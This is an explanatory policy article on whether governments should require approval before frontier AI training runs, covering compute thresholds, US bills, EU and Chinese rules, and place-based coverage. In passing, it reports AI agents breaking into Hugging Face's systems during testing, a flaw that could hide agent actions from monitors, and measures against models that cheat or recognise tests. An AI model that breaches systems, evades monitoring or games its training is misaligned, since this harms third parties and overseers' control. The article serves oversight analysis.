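# Limiting prior approval of frontier AI training to particular places or developers

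## What it means to need approval before a training run

Under prior approval of AI training, nobody may start training a model until a public authority has permitted it. Such proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have argued about whether developers should need permission to train such a model, only to sell it, or not at all. Another dispute is whether the requirement must apply to everyone who does the same thing, or whether a legislature can limit it to certain places or a handful of companies. The answer depends on what the authority is approving and why approval should come before training.

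### The training run and its stages

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training run is the computation that produces or changes them. The numbers start out random. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the system has no abilities at that point and gains them by processing enormous amounts of data.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write, translate and program. Developers then train the same weights further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader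 scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

The difference between the stages matters to a regulator. During pretraining a model only predicts text, but during reinforcement learning it often runs code and uses tools, so it can do things its developer did not intend while it is still being trained.

### Estimating the compute in advance

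Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses. It appeals to lawmakers as a yardstick because a developer can estimate it from the plan alone. For the usual design of language model the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and then only those count.)

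Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion (4×10^11) parameters on 40 trillion (4×10^13) tokens of text. The run needs 6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^13 = 9.6×10^25 operations, just under a compute threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 50 trillion tokens would take 1.2×10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. The run reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, so using a little over 4% more text than first planned would trigger the duty to get approval.

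An authority can check the developer's compute figure against the hardware. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second that achieves 40% of that in practice performs 4×10^14 operations a second. A cluster of 50,000 such chips performs 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate because the model also uses computation to write its attempts. If the developer of the smaller run trained on every token the model wrote, each token would take about eight operations per parameter, or 3.2×10^12 operations. About 1.25 trillion tokens of attempts would use up the 4×10^24 operations left under the threshold, and nobody knows exactly how many attempts the model will need when the run begins. So a law has to specify whether later stages count towards the total, and an approval has to cap computation across all stages if it is to have much effect.

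### Prior approval and its relatives

In the strict sense, prior approval means that an act is unlawful until a public authority permits it. A developer breaks the rule by starting a training run without permission, even if the model is harmless. Training a dangerous model with permission does not break this rule, though it may break others.

Several other duties look similar from a distance. Take the run of 1.2×10^26 operations and suppose that its developer wants to begin in March.

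Under prior approval, a training run is unlawful until an authority permits it. The developer files much the same information as it would under a notification rule, including the run's planned size, site and starting date. Notification, however, lets the developer begin once it has reported, or once a waiting period has passed, even if the authority does nothing. Registration requires only that the developer enter its name and address in an official register, so the authority learns who is in the business but does not judge any particular run. Some statutes make approval resemble notification by treating the authority's silence after a deadline as consent.

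The run starts in March. In April an independent firm conducts an outside audit by inspecting the data centre and writing a report. A bad report may damage the developer's reputation or lead to the loss of its insurance, but the run stays lawful unless another rule gives the report legal effect. In May a court or agency issues a stop order requiring this developer to halt. Because the run was lawful until then, the government has to act first and give its reasons. In June the legislature imposes a general pause, suspending all runs above 10^26 operations for two months, however good a developer's safeguards are. The run resumes in August and ends in September. The developer now needs a release licence, which is prior approval for making the model available, though its own staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

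The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* similarly distinguishes among tracking model creation, licensing it, and licensing dissemination. These instruments can also be combined. Smith describes a single licence that a developer obtains before starting and keeps by meeting conditions throughout. He also describes a release licence with retroactive conditions on how the training was done. In his example of separate licences, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train there and another to deploy the result.

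Some real cases are hard to classify. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Florida's attorney general asked in September 2026 for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails with third-party approval. This is a request for a stop order, but if a court granted it on those terms, one company would need somebody's permission to continue. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, under which every company would prove that its safeguards suffice before its models pass a set level of capability. They leave open who would enforce this and what part governments would play. The plan would amount to prior approval only if a public authority decided whether the proof was good enough.

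### What an authority could examine before the model exists

When a developer applies to begin pretraining, it has a data centre, a staff, a plan and its earlier models, but the new model does not exist yet and so cannot be tested.

Security is the easiest to inspect. Smith lists controls on who can reach the model, programmes against disloyal insiders and hardware protection for the weights, all of which an inspector can check before training begins. The authority could also ask for a forecast of what the model will be able to do, with supporting results from smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did roughly this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned RL run and first collected evidence from smaller-scale training. The authority could also ask for a testing schedule that states how often the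 developer will evaluate the unfinished model, which results would make it stop training, and who has the power to stop it. The policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares already share a commitment to tests during training, so the authority would mainly be making an existing promise enforceable.

A safety case combines these pieces into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to safety-critical industries. That definition covers deployment, but *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the idea to decisions about training. One of its four types of argument is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Before pretraining, that claim can rest only on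 a forecast. The hypothetical safety cases that Anthropic has published assume a later stage, when a model has already triggered warnings in capability tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is the most concrete attempt to move the safety case earlier. It says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

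The proposed contents are quite specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures of three sorts:

- **Alignment**, which means getting the model to act as its developer intends. Developers would clean training tasks of opportunities to cheat, and would track whether the model recognises that it is under test, with thresholds that block the run.
- **Containment.** Developers would attack their own sealed test environments with partly trained versions of the model, and would keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can rewrite.
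- **Monitoring.** A live system would alert a person on call and could pause the run automatically.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also describes a decision procedure in which several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case and can each veto the run.

This is approval before training, except that everyone with a veto works for the applicant. It also covers only the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, when a pretrained model already exists and evaluators can test it. A public authority that required approval between pretraining and RL would have far better evidence than one that had to decide before pretraining began, but the developer would already have created weights worth stealing. Thezvi welcomes the list as a great improvement on current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.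 Thezvi would also count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

### Why put the gate at training

Some harms, most plainly theft, can happen before a model is released. Smith points out that a rival state could steal a frontier model soon after it is trained on a poorly secured cluster, and a release licence months later would come too late to prevent the theft. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that Congress could make companies fix this weakness before they train more powerful models.

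A model can also cause problems before release, when only its developer's staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company withdrew access while it built new tests and monitoring. Agents can do damage during training and testing too, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already required safeguards before deployment for models of "High" capability, and during development as well for "Critical" ones.

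Rules that take effect only when a model goes on the market tend to miss all this. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't cover internal research models or pre-market testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, likewise covers models it has deployed externally but covers internal use only in some cases.

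These are reasons to regulate training, but requiring a permit needs a further argument. A legislature could instead order every developer to secure its weights and disconnect its training clusters from the internet, and punish those that fail. A permit adds an outsider's judgement before the risk begins. Events in 2026 give some support for requiring that judgement. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the company made resumption depend on safeguards meeting a standard it had never published, so outsiders would learn nothing even if it followed its procedure perfectly. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October after a later pause. Three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses from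 a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An authority with the power to withhold permission could have insisted on verification before training resumed.

### Why not

The most serious objection is that the authority would have to judge something nobody can foresee. If tests on a finished model miss important failures, a forecast made before the model exists will miss more. The choice of measure is also in doubt. OpenAI favours basing its proposed thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom.

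Defenders of prior approval can answer that much of the application does not depend on prediction. For example, whether an employee could walk out with the weights depends on the building and its computers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) takes a similar approach. Because OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment during the research stage, it depends on containment and monitoring there, keeps frontier training off the live internet, and requires a safety review before a model moves to internal use and then to release. A permit granted in stages, with a low ceiling at first and a higher one after each round of tests, would require even less prediction. This reply seems right, but it narrows what the permit covers. The authority would certify that the developer can contain the model and stop the run, but could say little about whether the result will be safe.

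Companies' first objection to prior approval is delay. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro contrasts development cycles of months with federal reviews that can take years. He also warns that officials with a veto would use it for political ends, and that foreign developers would carry on regardless. He is writing about approval before release, but waiting for approval before training could be worse for the developer, because its cluster would stand idle. However, developers already face some delay. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. A common rule would at least keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, which is OpenAI's argument for shared standards. It would not restrain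 rivals beyond the law's reach or prevent political misuse, for which the usual remedies are published criteria, deadlines and appeal to a court.

Officials may also lack the knowledge to decide. Smith, who favours licensing, found that machine learning expertise was concentrated in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government, and called for in-house specialists, computing resources and the power to act fast. Hiring specialists would help with security inspections, but it would not supply the missing science. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on evaluation and audit methods that do not yet exist, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. Without such methods,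 an authority can refuse everything, approve everything, or limit itself to what it can check. Only the last is worth building, and its approval would mean only that a developer had passed those checks.

### Who has to apply

OpenAI responded to the Florida request by saying it was open to working with states on policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". Every approval scheme has to settle whether it applies to one company or the whole industry. It does this in its coverage rule, the part of the law that decides who or what needs approval.

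Place-based coverage depends on a link to a territory, such as where the chips are located or where the developer is based. Developer-based coverage depends on who trains the model. The law may identify these developers by size, past record or official designation. Activity-based coverage depends on what is done, such as training a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who does it or where.

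## Which laws and bills require approval, and of whom

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws of the United States, the European Union or China requires permission to start a training run. This covers US federal measures, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, the EU's AI Act, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI services. Other countries may have their own rules.

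Governments have come closer to requiring permission for release than for training. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department caused Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and a bill in the Senate would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model. Most of the few proposals that cover training would pause it altogether, license whole companies, or limit how fast they may advance, rather than require a permit for each training run.

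### The executive order and the June suspension

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June 2026. Its central provision, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), is a request that developers voluntarily give the government their advanced models for review, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

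A model's skill at cyber tasks determines whether the review covers it. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, several agencies must develop classified tests and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can calculate before training whether a run will exceed 10^26 operations, but not how the finished model will score on the classified tests. This rule therefore suits a review just before release and would be hard to use as a gate on training.

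The order also contains a disclaimer about licensing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the sentence, which begins with "nothing in this section" and rules out reading the section as authority for any mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) lists the activities concerned as the development, publication, release and distribution of new models. Training is part of development, so officials could not rely on the section to demand approval for a training run. The disclaimer covers only Section 3, which sets up the voluntary review, and does not affect any powers the government has under other laws.

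Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used such a power to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled public access to both. Export controls bar companies from supplying certain goods, software or technology to foreigners without a government licence. They are a form of prior approval, though Congress designed them for trade in sensitive technology and gave little thought to whether an AI model is safe for the public. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. The department withdrew the controls in full at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

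The controls worked as a stop order for Anthropic because its models were already public. They worked more like a licence for the next release by any company, since a prudent developer would now check that the government had no objection before launching. Both interventions concerned access to finished models and did not restrict the training of new ones.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had sent the companies a draft of its standards for the voluntary review by late July, but no draft was public by the end of that month. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety auditors. The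 White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

People disagree about whether all this amounts to licensing. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Mondaq says only that taking part in the review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The administration calls the review voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

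The administration is legally right, since a developer that releases a model without review does not violate the order. But the June controls showed how quickly the government can take a model off the market, which makes refusing review risky for any company with a model of similar ability. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the situation at release. If anything, developers have less protection than they would under ordinary licensing. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria beforehand and appeal against a refusal, whereas here the tests are classified and a developer has nothing to appeal against until the government acts.

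### Proposals that would reach training

Of the bills in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict training the most. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public.

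The threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations that some other measures use. The run of 9.6×10^25 operations in the earlier example is just under 10^26 but almost ten times the bill's limit, and the cluster of 50,000 chips would reach that limit in about six days. The ban on fine-tuning would also affect models already on sale. They could apparently stay available, but a developer that found a dangerous flaw in one could not correct it by further training during the pause, unless the bill made an exception.

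The rules after the pause are less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, promises "model review processes" for both development and deployment, and an agency that monitors frontier systems at all stages. That could mean developers would need a permit before each training run, or only that they would have to follow rules while they train.

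The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, so no permit would be available for it. Violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while The Standard describes a definition limited to systems that surpass it across most fields. Under the broader definition, the agency might have to prohibit many of the models awaiting approval. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

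Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would control entry to the industry by requiring every AI company to hold a public charter and seek reapproval every ten years. She released it as a framework on 1 October and has not introduced it as a bill. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need to be tested in isolated government facilities and then receive federal approval before release.

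Under this plan, every AI company needs a charter, and its size determines who grants it. A start-up whose valuation rose from $900 million to $1.1 billion in a funding round might then need permission from Congress, rather than the agency, to continue operating. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a university, or a bank that trains its own model, would need a charter. If the term covered everyone who trains frontier models, training them without a charter would be unlawful. A company with a charter would not need separate permission for each training run, so the authority would be judging the developer and would learn little about any particular model.

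The proposal closest to a check on individual training runs is an outline for legislation that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, published on 30 November. It would require companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or deploy them internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also lists safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The risk assessment would amount to prior approval only if a public authority had to accept it before the run began. Common Dreams describes the government's power to block a model as part of the proposal for independent safety testing, so that power seems to apply after training.

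### Bills that would control release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a release licence. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime under which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations would evaluate models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Developers would not need the licence to train a model, so the regulator could not address poor security during training unless the licence's conditions applied retrospectively to that period.

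The SAFE AI Act is more intrusive, though less clearly a licence. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says in the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that developers should have to show their work before their systems go into wide use.

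A power to block and a licence have different effects when the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, a model would stay off the market if the authority never answered the application, whereas with a power to block, a model that had passed its tests could presumably go ahead unless the secretary objected. But SAFE would bring in evaluators much earlier, before a company's own staff used the model, which is when several of the failures of 2026 came to light.

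The draft also contains a power that could restrict training without requiring developers to apply for approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". The obvious input is training compute. If a company had to keep each run below 10^27 operations, a larger run would be illegal until CAISI agreed to a higher limit, however good the company's safeguards were. Asking CAISI to raise the limit would be much like applying for approval to train. This seems to be the most likely way for the current bills to lead to prior approval of training, but it depends on how CAISI chose to use the power. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary's power to order an emergency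 halt would begin almost at once.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a simpler coverage rule. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and could not deploy the system unless they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming by the system, according to Congress Docket's summary.

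Developers would have to participate in testing before release, but Biometric Update mentions no score that a model has to reach. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently still deploy a model that did alarmingly badly. That makes the bill weaker than a licence, although the department would also have to produce a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could lead to a licence. Another bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would combine a framework for tests before deployment with voluntary reporting of incidents.

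### Bills that rely on audits and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and undergo outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Auditors, rather than developers, would hold the licences it provides for. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could issue them to the independent organisations that assess developers.

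Under the bill, a developer would need no permission to train or release a model. But if the developer's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development, including a training run in progress. The government would first have to identify the danger, which is difficult if the most informative evidence is inside the company. The bill's audits and incident reports are presumably meant to supply that evidence.

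WLRN describes the bill's audits and assessments as depending on a company's revenue and resources, whereas Saxena describes its obligations as depending on what a system can do. These accounts are compatible, because a law can apply only to frontier models and put heavier duties on the larger companies that make them.

Trahan has since revised the bill, which as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that, according to a section-by-section summary she published on 19 November, the revised version would let more protective state laws stand. No bill text had followed a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements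 for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the least prescriptive of the three they compare, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

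At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would cost about $139 million, so the first test would be met at roughly 7×10^25 operations. The second test rules out nearly all new models, because a model still in training has earned nothing. The bill also covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing. It would not have covered the start of the Hugging Face breach that helped prompt it, because the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

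Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only with an order from a federal court in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft builds on a framework that covers developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

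None of these bills has become law, and any that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republicans. According to AP, Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join all the Democrats. A bill with strict approval requirements therefore has little chance unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident changes Republican votes.

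### State, European and Chinese law

American states have moved faster than Congress, but their laws focus on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. An Illinois auditor who finds that a company has broken its own safety rules will be able to report it, but won't be able to withdraw the company's permit, because the law doesn't require one.

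SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory with less revenue that trained such a model would have some duties, but not the heaviest ones.

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks once its general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for "systemic risk", or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. Because a developer can estimate compute from its plans, the duty may arise before the run reaches the threshold. The developer of the run of 9.6×10^25 operations would know at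 the planning stage that it had to notify the Commission, but it could start and continue training while the Commission read the notice.

China comes closer to requiring approval for release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, adopted in 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Filing formally resembles registration, but providers generally wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like a release licence. The measures also contain rules on training data, but they exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company there could therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without the assessment or filing.

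These measures use company size mainly to set requirements other than approval. SB 53, the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft use revenue to determine who must publish plans, accept auditors or maintain an off switch. The bills that would pause training or put a condition on release tend to define coverage by the model's compute or capability, and Jayapal's framework uses size only to determine which body gives approval. None of the measures limits approval to certain places within the legislature's own territory. A law that required only some developers, or only developers training in some places, to get approval for training would therefore be new both in the stage at which it applied and in how narrowly it applied.

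| Stage controlled | Measure | Main requirement | Coverage rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | Pause on training, then approval before deployment; approval of training unclear | Activity-based: 10^25 operations or more | In committee in both chambers |
| Operating as an AI company, and release | National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Charter for the company; approval of high-risk systems before release | Developer-based: every "AI company", with $1 billion valuation deciding who approves | Framework, no bill introduced |
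| Internal use and release, with possible limits on training | SAFE AI Act | Government tests and standards; power to block release; possible limits on development inputs | Activity-based: frontier models | Discussion draft |
| Release | MONITOR Act | Release licence | Activity-based: advanced models | Senate bill, not enacted |
| Release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Participation in federal testing | Activity-based: more than 10^26 operations | Senate bill, not enacted |
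| Release | China's Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing | Activity-based: public services that can influence opinion | In force |
| Release | Commerce Department export controls of June 2026 | Export licence | Developer-based: two named Anthropic models | Withdrawn at the end of June |
| Neither | EU AI Act | Notification | Activity-based: presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation | In force |
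| Neither | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review before release | Activity-based: models that pass a classified cyber threshold | In force |
| Neither | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits and incident reports; emergency suspension | Mixed: frontier models, and company revenue and resources | Original in committee; under revision |
| Neither | California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Mixed: more than 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
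| Neither | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to shut down; emergency orders | Mixed: training cost above $100 million and revenue of at least $500 million from the system | In committee |
| Neither | Anthropic's draft bill | Tests and outside evaluation; court order needed to stop a release | Mixed: very large models, and revenue or research spending | Private draft |
| Neither | New York RAISE Act | Safety and transparency duties | Developer-based: large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
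| Neither | Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Developer-based: frontier developers | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |

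## Requiring approval only in some places

A rule that requires approval only in some places has to specify what links a training run to a place. The link could be the location of the chips, the developer's head office, the engineers who direct the run, or the customers who buy the model, and all four can be in different countries.

### Four links between a run and a territory

Suppose a company based in California rents a cluster in Norway for the run of 1.2×10^26 operations in the earlier example. Its engineers in London start the run, monitor it and decide when to stop it, and the company plans to sell the finished model in the EU. Each of these links to a place would let a different government demand approval.

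| Link | Who could demand approval | How it could enforce the demand | How the company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Norway | Inspect the data centre or cut off its power | Rent chips in another country |
| Where the developer has its seat | The United States, and perhaps California | Fine the company or prosecute its managers | Move its seat, or train through a separate foreign company |
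| Where staff direct the run | The United Kingdom | Order the engineers to stop | Direct the run from another office |
| Where the developer sells the model | The European Union | Ban the model from sale | Sell elsewhere, or use the model only internally |

If US law required approval only for training on chips in the United States, the company could carry out this run without American approval and bring the model home afterwards. If the requirement depended on where the developer is based, the company would need approval even though none of the computation took place in the United States. A law can also use both criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes domestic regulation as covering systems trained in a country or by companies based there, so Norway and the United States could both require approval for this run. The company would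 need four separate approvals if all four governments required them.

A rule that depends on where a developer is based must define "based" carefully. Many Californian technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, and a subsidiary in Oslo might sign the contract for the computing cluster. US export rules use the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. It is harder to define where a training run is directed from, because engineers in several countries can share control of it. The most workable test is probably the workplace of the person with authority to stop the run.

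Norway belongs to the European Economic Area but not to the EU, so the EU could not simply treat the cluster as being on its own territory. The EU's AI Act already uses the sales link, since it applies to any provider that puts models on the EU market, wherever it is based. To control training, however, the EU would have to forbid the sale of any model whose developer had not obtained approval before training it. A developer that trained a model without approval and later decided to sell it in the EU could not comply.

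A rule based on chip location also needs a way to count a run that uses several sites. If the company did 60% of the computation in Norway and 40% in Sweden, the parts would be 7.2×10^25 and 4.8×10^25 operations. The run would fall below a threshold of 10^26 in both countries unless each country counted the whole run.

### The argument for limiting approval by place

The case for requiring approval only in certain places has four premises: frontier training, or the risk from it, is concentrated there; the government has legal power there; covering other places would add burdens without making anyone safer; and developers will not simply move the work. Congress reasoned similarly about concentrated wrongdoing when it required certain states and counties to obtain preclearance for voting changes.

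Training capacity is concentrated by country. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on about 500 systems and found that the United States had roughly 75% of their combined performance in March 2025, and China 15%. The largest system was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 chips. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, so the shares are rough.

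Plans for new sites are concentrated too. By August 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). That is more than five times the state's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts, and companies will never build much of what they have planned.

The risk is less concentrated than the chips. Someone who steals a model's weights in Memphis can copy them to any country within minutes, and an AI agent that escapes from a test can attack computers anywhere. Physical security does depend on the site, so the concentration of chips is a better reason to require approval of a site's security than to require approval based on what the finished model might do. It also supports other kinds of coverage, such as coverage by company. Belfield points out that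 frontier governance can focus on the five to ten biggest companies, wherever they put their data centres.

Legal power is the easiest premise to defend. A frontier cluster is large, expensive and visible, and officials can inspect it or have its electricity cut off. But this does not explain why a country would require approval in only part of its territory, since Congress has as much power over a data centre in Ohio as over one in Texas. The premise matters more when comparing countries, and for US states, which face constitutional limits on regulating conduct outside their borders.

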